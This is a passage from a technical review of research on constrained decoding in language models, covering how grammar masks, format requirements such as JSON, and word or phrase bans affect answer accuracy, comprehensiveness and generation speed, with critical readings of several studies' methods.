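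They tested it with Mistral-7B on 14 small grammars. The KL divergence between true conditioning and the output averaged about 0.04 with the correction, 0.16 with masking and 0.35 with ASAp, which they limited to 100 samples per grammar. An output took 2.5 seconds with the correction, 3.0 with masking and 16.6 with ASAp. The correction may be faster than masking because it avoids some unnecessarily long outputs. It was worse than masking on two of the 14 grammars and on one of four database queries.

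These figures measure closeness to the model's own distribution, and Özgü and colleagues did not report whether the outputs were more often correct. The method also needs examples of valid outputs. If only one output in ten million is valid, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none.

A poor estimate of h can be worse than none. Nie and colleagues tried a low-compute estimate that looks only one token ahead. It reduced the distortion by 14% for bracket strings but increased it for three JSON formats. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the language model itself for grammar-constrained decoding.

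### When every valid output is improbable

Even perfect conditioning only preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid outputs. Suppose a model gives almost all its probability to answers that the required format cannot express. Two valid outputs remain, with probabilities of three in a million and one in a million. Perfect conditioning chooses them 75% and 25% of the time, even if both are wrong. If the model ranks its improbable outputs badly, conditioning preserves that ranking.

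The bracket strings are an extreme case because Qwen3-8B gives all the valid ones together a probability of about one in ten million. True conditioning there means copying the proportions within that tiny part of the model's distribution. Nie and colleagues show that masking gets those proportions wrong, but the right proportions wouldn't necessarily give useful answers.

In such cases, it may help more to change the prefix so that valid outputs become likely. Reddy and colleagues point out that the retained mass depends on the text before the constrained part. If the model first writes an unconstrained draft, the mask may remove much less probability when the model converts that draft to the required format.

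## Does forcing a format make answers worse?

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether models give worse answers when they have to use a fixed format such as JSON. Their experiments differ in whether the masked and unmasked models get the same prompt and whether a right answer in the wrong format counts as right, and these differences explain much of the disagreement.

### How the dispute began

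Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. They compared three set-ups, from strictest to loosest. In JSON mode, the software enforces the format; in the second, the prompt asks for it; and in the third, the model answers in prose and a second step converts the answer. The third set-up scored almost the same as plain prose for most models. Strict formats sometimes helped with classification. On DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnosis questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode, possibly because the format limited the answers it could give.

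Will Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that makes software for enforcing formats. He disputed the conclusion that structured generation hurts performance. In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo found the rebuttal compelling for the model it covered, Llama-3-8B. He summarises its main complaints as poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the misuse of a second model to extract answers. If the prose version gets a good prompt and the JSON version gets a bad one, the gap between them is weak evidence about JSON. Castillo still did not conclude that formats are harmless.

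### Errors after a forced opening brace

Reddy and colleagues trace the harm to low retained mass at the start of the output, where the model would normally write a sentence but the format requires a brace. In their example, the model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and output a JSON object containing only an answer. Under the mask, it answered 27 with a confidence of 0.46. The correct answer is 14.

The number 27 is an intermediate step in the solution, where 2x − 1 = 27 gives 2x = 28 and x = 14. The model's other candidates included 28 and 84, the value of 6x. It had apparently begun the algebra, but the format left no room to write it out. The model's later predictions depend on the text in the prefix, not on how improbable that text was, so a forced brace does harm only if the model continues badly after a brace. The same thing could happen without a mask if the model wrote this JSON by itself.

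Reddy and colleagues' remedy is draft-conditioned constrained decoding, which has two steps:

1. The model writes an unconstrained draft, including its reasoning.
2. The software adds the draft to the prompt, and the model writes the final output under the mask.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, the draft raised the average retained mass for a 1-billion-parameter model from 0.46 to 0.82. The table shows accuracy on the easier GSM8K problems, where the format did include a list of steps. An answer counted only if it was correct and in the required format.

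| Model | Format requested in the prompt | Mask | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5% | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.3% | 49.4% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.1% | 81.6% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.1% | 86.4% | 95.2% |

These are large gains for a method that needs no training. On MATH500, the method took 13% to 46% more time than masking alone, depending on the model. It still outperformed masking alone in three tests that gave both methods the same total number of tokens.

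The gains don't show that low retained mass caused the original errors, because a draft also gives the model a finished solution to copy. In four models on MATH500, the final output was right in 73% to 84% of cases where the draft was right, and in at most 3.3% of cases where the draft was wrong. When Reddy and colleagues chose among five drafts, picking the one with the highest retained mass worked less well than a majority vote. Retained mass probably indicates how unfamiliar the required text is to the model, but it is a poor substitute for checking the answer.

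### The constraint tax in small models

Small models may have the most trouble solving a problem and formatting the answer at once. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on short synthetic problems, such as two-step arithmetic. Enforcing a JSON format with only an answer field raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. A program can detect a missing brace but not a wrong number, so these errors are more dangerous than invalid outputs.

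The loss almost disappears if we count only right answers that the program could accept. These made up 12.0% of outputs without the mask and 11.0% with it. Most of the accuracy lost under the mask came from right answers the program would have rejected anyway.

In a smaller test of four models, Ray also varied how much room the format left for reasoning. Accuracy was 31.5% when the prompt asked for JSON without enforcing it, and 26.8% with an enforced answer-only format. It rose to 36.5% when the enforced format included a reasoning field, and to 40.7% when the model solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards. So at least part of the "constraint tax" comes from formats that leave out reasoning, which is easy to fix.

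### Three kinds of constraint

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt and required format the same and changed only whether the software enforced the format, to separate the mask's effect from the prompt's. They used eleven open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters and distinguished three kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | What the mask controls | Example |
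|---|---|---|
| Format | The structure of the output | A JSON object with an answer field |
| Validity | What the answer can be | Exactly four letters |
| Reasoning | How the model reasons | The text must begin "Let's think step by step" |

With the prompt held fixed, adding format and validity constraints together almost always raised accuracy. Format constraints alone often had little effect, because many models already followed the format. Validity constraints gave more consistent gains of up to 17.4 percentage points.

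That largest gain came from Llama3-8B on a task that asks for the last letters of four names. The model's accuracy was 53.6% both without a mask and with a format constraint. A validity constraint requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. For the names Selina, Tasha, Jarrod and Maddy, the model correctly listed a, a, d and y, but then wrote "aaday". With the validity constraint, it wrote "aady". The veto helped because the blocked answer could not be right and the reasoning in the prefix already contained the correct letters.

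Other evidence on validity constraints is less favourable. When Reddy and colleagues required GSM8K answers to be integers instead of free text, accuracy under masking fell by 3.4 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 18.6 points in a 3-billion-parameter one. The second figure may be too high, because its starting score of 81.6% matches the 7-billion-parameter model in their main results, where the 3-billion-parameter model scored 73.2%. Nguyen and colleagues also required integers on GSM8K and saw gains in all nine models they tested, but they added the integer rule and the format mask together and compared the result with no mask at all.

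Reasoning constraints had mixed effects. On the 2026 AIME, forcing the opening "Let's think step by step" raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 81.9% to 84.3% but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%.

A small additional experiment is closer to an ordinary word ban. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then masked both words and allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". The substitutes must have had very low probabilities, since the prompt had asked for exactly one of the two original words. Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. The best model dropped from 94.6% to 85.8%. Its choices among improbable words were still usually correct, but its error rate more than doubled.

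### What the proof covers

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a mask cannot make answers worse:

1. Fix the prompt and the reasoning, and assume that the mask allows the right answer.
2. At each token of that answer, the mask divides the token's probability by the retained mass.
3. Retained mass is never more than 1, so the probability of the right answer either stays the same or rises.

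The proof is valid, but it counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong. Nguyen and colleagues apply the same rule strictly in their experiments, rejecting even correct JSON if the model puts it inside the Markdown markers that chatbots often place around code. Prompted for JSON on GSM8K, Gemma2-9B scored 0% without a mask and 86.7% with one. It scored 83.6% when it could reason in prose before a second step formatted the answer, so it could evidently already solve most of the problems.

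The scoring matters. Suppose a model usually answers in prose but occasionally in JSON, and the software keeps only the JSON answers, without changing their relative frequencies.

| Output | No constraint | Conditioned on JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer in prose | 80% | 0% |
| Wrong answer in prose | 15% | 0% |
| Right answer in JSON | 3% | 60% |
| Wrong answer in JSON | 2% | 40% |

The constraint raises accuracy from 3% to 60% under strict scoring, but lowers it from 83% to 60% under lenient scoring, which accepts a right answer in any format. Strict scoring suits a program that can read only JSON, while lenient scoring is better for measuring whether the format has damaged the model's reasoning.

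In general, let m be the share of unconstrained outputs that already have the required format, J the accuracy of those outputs, and W the accuracy of the rest. Under lenient scoring, conditioning on the format changes accuracy by

(1 − m) × (J − W)

In the example, m is 5%, J is 60% and W is about 84%, which gives a loss of 23 points. The constraint lowers accuracy when the model is less accurate inside the format than outside it, which is the general worry about vetoes applied to formats. If the model nearly always follows the format without the constraint, m is close to 1 and the constraint changes little. The formula assumes true conditioning, so accuracy when masking one token at a time can be higher or lower than the formula gives.

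Reddy and colleagues' results show the same reversal in practice, when Qwen2.5-14B was asked to answer the MATH500 problems in JSON. Without a mask, 70.8% of the answers were right, but in their main results only 47.0% were both right and in the required format. With the mask, the score was 47.6%. The mask therefore lowered the score by 23 points under lenient scoring and raised it by less than one point under strict scoring.

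Although the proof holds the reasoning fixed, under strict scoring its result also applies to whole outputs, including the reasoning, because the mask divides the probability of every valid output by numbers no greater than 1. The more important condition is that the prompt stays the same, so the proof does not cover a switch from reasoning in prose to reasoning inside JSON. That switch can sharply reduce accuracy. On the last-letter task, Llama3-8B scored 71.0% when it reasoned in prose and then gave a JSON answer, but 2.0% when it reasoned inside the JSON, even though both versions used a mask. The gap was only 2.4 points for Qwen3.5-27B, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better with its reasoning inside the JSON.

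### Using the proof to check experiments

If adding a mask lowers strict accuracy by more than chance would explain, either the researchers also changed something else or the mask blocked outputs that their scoring would have accepted.

Ray's most striking result fails this check. He asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to turn 200 requests for meetings into JSON for a calendar program. All 200 outputs were valid with or without a mask, but 91.5% were right without it and only 48.0% with it. Almost all the errors with the mask were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

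The calendar result is weak evidence about masks in general, although Ray presents it as the clearest evidence that enforcing a format can change the content. A mask that allows everything the model already writes has almost nothing to remove, so it could not have caused a loss of 43.5 points. The enforced format may have been stricter than the validity check, for instance about spacing or field order, or the software may have had a fault. In a separate test, the accuracy of one model, SmolLM2, changed when Ray switched to a different program for running models. The calendar result is still a useful warning to anyone who deploys such software.

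Some of Reddy and colleagues' results raise the same problem. On GSM8K, the strict accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 91.1% to 86.4% under the mask, which should not happen if the prompt requested the format the mask accepts. Their published instructions for a set of symbolic maths problems specify an expression between START and END markers, while their grammar requires double angle brackets. If they used those instructions in the masked runs too, the mask enforced a different format from the one in the prompt. Low retained mass would then result from this mismatch, which a better prompt could have prevented.

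### Is the prompt or the mask to blame?

Asking for a format can reduce accuracy even without a mask. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of the request and the mask separately in six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered maths, science and logic problems in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and the scoring was lenient. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered it by another 1.6.

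They then looked at the 72 combinations of model, task and format and found a statistically significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, the effect already appeared when the prompt asked for the format without a mask. Averaged over their tests, the mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Right answers seem to have been only slightly less common among the outputs the mask forced into the format.

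Reddy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on MATH500. Asking for JSON lowered their six models' scores by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28. Lee and colleagues used the same problems and also scored leniently. With JSON, their models lost an average of 6.6 points without a mask and 11.0 with one, so the mask accounted for about 4 points. That is more than the mask's average effect across all their tasks and formats, but far less than Reddy and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues used mostly newer models, and their format asked for a single block of reasoning instead of a list of steps. Neither experiment shows how much these differences affected the results.

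Part of the prompt's effect may come from shorter reasoning. In Lee and colleagues' tests, 71% of formatted answers were shorter than the same model's free answer, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Models were most likely to go from a right answer to a wrong one when the format made the output much shorter or much longer, and this pattern was almost the same with and without a mask.

Formats can also harm writing. When Lee and colleagues asked five models, without a mask, to write essays and other texts in LaTeX, a judge model's quality scores fell by 5 to 16 points. Stripping out the LaTeX commands before judging barely changed the scores, so the prose itself was probably worse.

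### Newer and larger models

Lee and colleagues found little or no format tax in two recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, with or without a JSON mask. Both did somewhat better on logic puzzles when they used JSON. Training on structured output may explain these results, but the companies don't publish enough about their methods to tell.

GPT-5.4 nano is an exception. It did well with JSON masks and when the prompt asked for XML without enforcing it, but an XML mask lowered its accuracy on maths by an average of 59 points. It filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. On one prompt with the same mask, it scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training on structured output focused on JSON and did not carry over to other grammars. If so,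 this is a clear case of a mask pushing a model into a region it has learned badly, and the remedy would be more training on that region.

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that requiring a format makes answers worse when a problem already takes a model close to its limit. Most of the experiments requested JSON in the prompt without using a mask. On 100 hard competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% without JSON to 52.5% with it. Haiku scored 80.7% when the prompt asked for the same details in prose, so the longer instructions explain only part of the drop.

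Fan's format was very different from Lee and colleagues', which may explain why their results for the same model seem to conflict. Fan's instructions were 1,774 characters long and asked for known values, an approach, and a check of every step. Much of Haiku's loss came from answers cut off by the length limit. GPT-4o mini, an older model, lost 28 points even with four times the token limit and no unfinished answers, so the length limit is not the whole explanation.

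Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 AIME problems, where its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it had to use JSON. That is a difference of seven problems, too few to establish that stronger models still lose accuracy when forced to use a format. On easier school problems, none of Fan's four main models showed a significant loss. Fan cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which fits the results on easier problems if most of those tasks were well within the models' abilities.

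### Reasoning before formatting

Both sides agree that models usually do better when they reason freely and format the answer afterwards, which Ray calls "reason free, constrain late". When Lee and colleagues had models answer in prose and then convert the answer to the required format, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in two. Turning on a model's thinking mode, so that it reasoned before writing the formatted answer, raised accuracy in 43 comparisons but lowered it in 11. In Fan's tests, Haiku scored 54.3% with JSON, 82.0% when it reasoned first, and 89.0% without JSON.

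Nguyen and colleagues also tested a method that needs no second step. It lets the model reason in prose and applies the mask only after the model outputs a signal that it has finished. This method added fewer than 15 tokens to an answer and was often the most accurate of those they compared.

It is less clear whether a mask does harm when it applies only after the reasoning. Reddy and colleagues tested a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH500, and its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 51.2% when they masked only the final answer. Accuracy was 62.6% when they left that answer unmasked and had another small model convert it to JSON under a mask. The second model may have helped simply because the reasoning model was bad at writing JSON.

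Some interfaces leave no room for reasoning. Fan forced GPT-4o mini to submit its maths answers through a function call, which is how models operate other software. The model wrote only the function's arguments, without reasoning first, and scored 10%, compared with 60% in free text. GPT-4o did much better when calling the function was optional. In 70 of 100 cases it wrote its reasoning and called the function in the same response, and its overall accuracy was 57%, about the same as in free text.

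## What happens when words and phrases are banned?

Operators ban swear words, competitors' names, and stock phrases that make text sound machine-written. They can enforce these bans with a mask, backtracking, or an instruction in the prompt. These methods can have very different effects even with the same list of banned words.

### Banning a phrase by its first token

The simplest way to ban a word is to mask its first token, but this also blocks every other word that begins with that token. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may write as "cat" followed by "atonic", so banning it this way means masking "cat". Likewise, masking the first token of "voice barely above a whisper" removes "voice" from the whole story.

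Masking only the last token of the phrase would leave "voice" available, but the model could then write "voice barely above a" and have to finish without "whisper", as in the PyTorch example.

Paech and colleagues wanted to remove "slop", their term for words and phrases that models overuse. In creative writing by Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human text. They compiled lists of up to 8,000 such patterns, generated 1,000 pieces of writing under each condition, and had GPT-5 score the results out of 100.

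Without a ban, the model scored 67.8. Masking the first tokens of all 8,000 patterns lowered the score to 28 and made the text repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. The researchers consider this method unusable even with 2,000 patterns. Eight thousand tokens would be only about 3% of Gemma's vocabulary, but the masked tokens probably include many of the words a story needs most.

When Paech and colleagues enforced the same lists by backtracking instead of masking, the writing did not get worse. The model could do without the banned phrases, so most of the damage from masking must have come from the other words that the mask removed. That damage is therefore not strong evidence that vetoes push models into unreliable regions.

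### Going back to the start of the phrase

The Antislop sampler adds two rules to ordinary backtracking. It draws the replacement token using min-p, and if the draw produces the same token again, it lets the pattern through. Before the draw, it lowers the probability of the token that began the pattern by the formula

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. At full strength, the formula divides the probability by ten billion, which amounts to a complete ban. Lower settings allow a banned word when nothing else fits.

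Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 99% and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.05%. With s at 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.99%. "Mural" has about a twentieth of that, so min-p at 0.1 excludes it and the model still writes "Tapestry". With s at 0.4, the sampler suppressed about 90% of the banned patterns in ordinary writing but allowed them when the prompt explicitly asked for them.

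At full strength, the sampler removed every listed pattern, and the quality score rose slightly above the unrestricted model's. The increase may partly reflect a bias against clichés in GPT-5's scoring, and Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the test. They tested the sampler only on creative writing, where most phrases have many substitutes. Completely banning a drug's name in medical advice would leave far fewer substitutes.

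The main drawback is slower generation. Banning 1,000 patterns slowed it by 69% and banning 8,000 slowed it by 96%, so the same text took about 3 and 25 times as long, respectively. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst cases. Their faster implementation generates text in chunks and checks each chunk only when it is complete, so it often discards text that an earlier check would have stopped it from generating. They also developed a way to train the model to avoid the banned patterns, which avoids the delay.

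### A test with a party game

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word without using five forbidden words, and the others try to guess it. (Kamijo and colleagues named their stress test after the game, but it has no list of forbidden words.) *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) uses 194 cards from the Italian edition to compare three ways of enforcing the rules: listing the forbidden words in the prompt, masking related tokens in advance, and backtracking after a forbidden word appears.

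The advance mask covered every token that shared a beginning with a forbidden word or its stem. It blocked an average of 469 tokens per card, out of about 262,000. On one card it blocked 2,171, because the forbidden phrase "per la miseria" contains the Italian words for "for" and "the". The mask therefore also removed unrelated words such as "larghezza" ("width").

The table shows results for descriptions by Gemma 3 4B. Two models then tried to guess each target. A guess counted as correct if the target's first token was among the ten most likely next tokens.

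| Method | Followed the rules | Guessed by Gemma 3 4B | Guessed by gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Advance mask | 98.5% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 17.0% | 8.8% |

Every ban made the target harder to guess, which is the purpose of bans in the game. The advance mask performed about as well as backtracking, so blocking a few hundred extra tokens did little measurable harm to descriptions of at most 30 words. Unintended harm seems to depend heavily on how many common words the mask removes.

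Listing the forbidden words in the prompt produced the least useful descriptions. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the list makes a model too cautious and leads it to leave out information, while blocking tokens pushes it towards less obvious but more precise wording. Human players also guessed more of the targets when software enforced the ban (38%, about 24 of 63) than when the prompt did (23%, about 15 of 64), but chance could explain the difference.

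Banning tokens also caused problems. About 6% of the descriptions written under the bans switched language, which never happened with the prompt. Gemma wrote a fluent but wrong description of semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear. That error may reflect a small model's limited knowledge rather than the ban, because Gemma also described semolina as a bump on the skin when Candussio and colleagues used a different method.

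That other method left every token available but weakened the model's internal representations of the forbidden words. Gemma followed the rules on only 56% of the cards, and 45% of the descriptions shown to human guessers switched language. A ban can therefore make text less coherent without setting any probability to zero.

When gpt-oss-20b wrote the descriptions with its reasoning turned off, it used the target word on 17.5% of cards under either token ban, compared with 3.1% under the prompt. The instructions didn't forbid this, but it ruins the game and makes guessing easy, so scores for these descriptions are hard to interpret. Gemma used the target word on fewer than 4% of cards under every method.

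### The same word in different tokens

A mask can also let a banned word through, because most words can be split into tokens in several ways. When a mask blocks the single token for "unbelievable", for example, a model can still build the word from "un", "bel" and "ievable".

In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) asked open-weight models to replace bracketed words in news articles. Across more than 11,000 trials, they found many cases where the output contained the original word in different tokens. They call these "phantom edits" and argue that the models treated a change of tokens as a change of word.

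Many of these cases may have a simpler explanation. In about 72% of the phantom edits analysed in Gemma 3 4B, one token replaced another, usually because only one version of the word included a leading space. The word came directly after a bracket in the input, so if the model dropped the bracket and copied the word, it would naturally use the version with a space.

In a follow-up experiment more relevant to vetoes, they masked the tokens that had produced phantom edits, which cut the rate of these edits to between 0% and 5%. The models also gave more real substitutes and, in most cases, left fewer words unchanged. The mask therefore improved performance by blocking a likely but useless output. The few remaining phantom edits used yet another sequence of tokens to write the same word.

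A ban on a letter avoids this problem, because software can mask every token that contains it. *Most Language Models can be Poets too* (2023) used such a filter to ban the letter "e". This worked better than training a model on text without the letter, because the trained model still used an "e" occasionally. But the paper warns that filters can severely impair a model's ability to write rare words, which it has to assemble from fragments.

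### Bans in the prompt

An instruction in the prompt covers all spellings of a word at once, and models often follow it well. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) studied an AI companion whose prompt banned poetic language and named specific words. The ban applied to the companion's replies but not to its descriptions of itself, and the named words were 9 to 15 times rarer in the replies, relative to length. But sensory words that the prompt did not name were still about twice as common in the replies as in the users' messages, and 13% of replies of one type contained an ellipsis, which the prompt had explicitly banned.

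Obeying the instruction can also make answers much less informative. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, asked seven instruction-tuned models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work or how to prepare for a job interview. They then added a ban to the prompt, such as "Do not use any commas in your response." Other bans covered colons, semicolons, bullet points, the word "the", or connecting words such as "however".

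A judge model compared each answer with an ordinary answer to the same question and rated how thoroughly both covered the topic. The loss in thoroughness ranged from 14% to 48%, depending on the model and the judge. The table shows the results when GPT-4o judged all seven models.

| Model | Loss of comprehensiveness | Ordinary answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 98% |
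| GPT-4o mini | 31% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 99% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 38% | 96% |
| Qwen3 30B | 38% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48% | nearly 100% |

Banning commas did more harm than any other single ban, with a loss of 71% in Qwen2.5 and 31% in Llama 3.1 8B. It also shortened Llama's average answer from 685 tokens to 297. Banning "the" led to losses of 51% and 24% in the same two models. Banning bullet points did the least harm, even though it most directly changes how an answer looks.

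More ordinary instructions had similar effects. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues told Qwen2.5 not to open with a phrase such as "Certainly!" and to start with the first substantive sentence, its answers shrank from 448 words to 113 and their comprehensiveness fell by 40%. Asking for a professional tone reduced comprehensiveness by 20%. Some of this may be reasonable, since a user who wants no pleasantries may also want a short answer, but that explanation is less convincing for a ban on commas.

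All these models are small or old by current standards, and the experiment did not include models that reason at length before answering. Such models can draft an answer before the ban applies, which might reduce the loss.

### Why the answers become shorter

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the problem a planning failure because the models can write a full answer without commas but do not plan one. Their best evidence comes from having the model answer freely and then rewrite its answer under the ban. The table shows the average percentage of the ordinary answer's length that remained under bans on commas and on "the".

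| Model | Ban from the start | Write first, revise after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

In one example, Qwen2.5 explained vaccines in 402 words without a ban and in 55 words when told not to use "the". Its revision of the 402-word answer had 323 words and kept all seven steps, so the model could clearly produce a full answer. But the table measures length rather than quality, and a model that revises has a complete answer to copy from, as it does in draft-conditioned decoding.

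Comparisons with base models suggest that the problem comes from instruction tuning. Under the same bans, comprehensiveness fell by 8% in base Llama and 11% in base Mistral, and rose by 7% in base Qwen. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that tuning teaches a model a few templates for a good answer, and that the model gives a minimal answer when a ban rules them out. However, base models aren't trained to follow instructions, and the paper reports compliance rates only for tuned models. If the base models often ignored the ban, it would have had little effect on their answers.

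The researchers also tried to predict the length of each answer from the model's internal activity just before it began to write. A linear formula explained between 51% and 94% of the variation in length, and it worked best in the models that lost the most. They take this as a sign that a short answer is already determined before the model starts writing. But the data mixed prompts with and without bans, and answers written under a ban were much shorter. A formula that only detected the ban would therefore predict length quite well, and it would do best where the ban had the largest effect.

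### Harm without a forced token

In these experiments, an instruction told the model to avoid commas, but no software masked them. The instruction changed only the prefix, and nothing forced the model to choose tokens to which it gave low probability, so renormalisation and the growth of the tail cannot explain why the answers got worse. They got worse because the model now gave more probability to a shorter kind of answer.

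Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tested whether full answers that obey the ban are improbable text. They measured the perplexity of each answer with the matching base model:

| Model | Ordinary answer | Short answer under the ban | Full answer, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

For Llama, the full answer under the ban was only about 0.2 bits per token harder to predict than the ordinary one, compared with 0.6 for Mistral and 1.3 for Qwen. This is good evidence that a long answer without commas or "the" is not especially strange text, at least for Llama and Mistral.

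They add that the short answers were no more predictable than the full ones, so the models were not just producing safer text. The finding about predictability holds for Llama and Qwen but not for Mistral. The comparison also makes long answers look more predictable, because the opening of a text is usually harder to predict than the rest and makes up more of a short answer.

The base model's perplexity is an indirect measure because the tuned model wrote the answers. Tuning may have made a full answer without commas improbable under the tuned model, even though it is fairly ordinary under the base model. If so, the ban led the tuned model to give a shorter answer and stay out of this low-probability region, rather than pushing it into a region it had learned badly. Its revised answers show that it could have written a good full answer without commas.

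### Missing information and false information

A short answer may leave out facts without adding any false ones. To measure how much was lost, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had GPT-4o list the factual claims in ordinary answers to eight of the questions, then check whether each claim also appeared in the answers written under a ban. On average, 49.8% of the claims did.

This probably overstates the effect of the bans. Two ordinary answers to the same question would also make different claims, and the paper doesn't report how much they overlap. Mistral's answers without bullet points give a rough estimate of that overlap. They were slightly longer than its ordinary answers, and GPT-4o rated them only 3% less comprehensive, but they contained 59% of the original claims. If about 60% is a normal overlap, bans that left 50% did much less damage than the raw figure suggests.

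Human ratings are stronger evidence that information was lost. Ten evaluators with graduate training in science or engineering compared 960 pairs of answers without knowing which had been written under a ban.

| Rating | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | −17% | −27% | −47% |
| Helpfulness | −17% | −27% | −44% |
| Readability | −9% | −15% | −32% |
| Correctness | −6% | −11% | −22% |

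Correctness fell least in all three models. Even that fall does not prove that the answers contained more false claims, because evaluators were told to deduct marks for oversimplification as well as errors, and nobody counted new false claims. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the answers left things out, but only weak evidence that they said more false things.

The measured loss also depends on whether the judge rates answers individually or side by side. When GPT-4o mini rated Llama's answers individually, the bans lowered quality by only 3.5%, compared with a 23% loss of comprehensiveness in side-by-side comparisons. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that individual ratings miss most of the damage. Such ratings probably do overlook omissions, since a judge can't easily detect a missing fact without another answer for comparison. But a side-by-side comparison can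 also make an adequate short answer look poor.

### A ban that appeared to improve reasoning

Shorter answers can also be more accurate. In *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints*, Jehu-Appiah (2026) expected that banning the verb "to be" would change how models reason. As a control, he also banned 20 filler words, such as "very", "really" and "just", and predicted no effect.

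Across six models and seven kinds of reasoning task, banning filler helped most, raising accuracy from 83.0% with no ban to 89.0%. Banning "to have" raised it to 88.0%, and banning "to be" to 86.7%. Asking the models to check their assumptions, without banning anything, raised it to 87.2%.

The results behind the average differ widely. The table includes only answers that obeyed the ban, which raises the overall figure for the filler ban to 89.7%.

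| Model | No ban | Filler words banned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 96.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.9% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 88.9% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 82.7% |

Jehu-Appiah suggests that any ban disrupts a model's fluent but shallow habits and makes it monitor its own output. He formed this explanation after seeing the results, and his scoring method could also explain them. A program extracted each final answer by matching set patterns, and he excluded responses in which it found none. Without a ban, only 182 of the 520 planned answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro could be scored, so the model's large improvement is weak evidence that bans help.

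Formatting may also have affected the scores. On ethical dilemmas, where the filler ban raised accuracy from 75% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4's ordinary responses contained about twice as many headings, bullets and other structural markers as those written under the ban. The program may have picked out the wrong option more often when responses had more formatting. Accuracy did not improve on maths problems or syllogisms, but it was already above 92% on both.

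The filler ban made answers 5% to 25% shorter, depending on the task, a milder version of the effect that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found. The two papers' results are compatible because a model can drop examples and qualifications, which lowers its score for comprehensiveness, and still choose the right option. When Wang, Feng and colleagues masked words such as "wait", the reasoning also became shorter, with no clear change in accuracy in the larger models.

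### Blocking memorised text

Some bans target passages that a model has memorised from its training data, usually to protect privacy or copyright. The model often assigns the banned continuation a probability close to 1, so blocking it can remove nearly all the probability at a single step.

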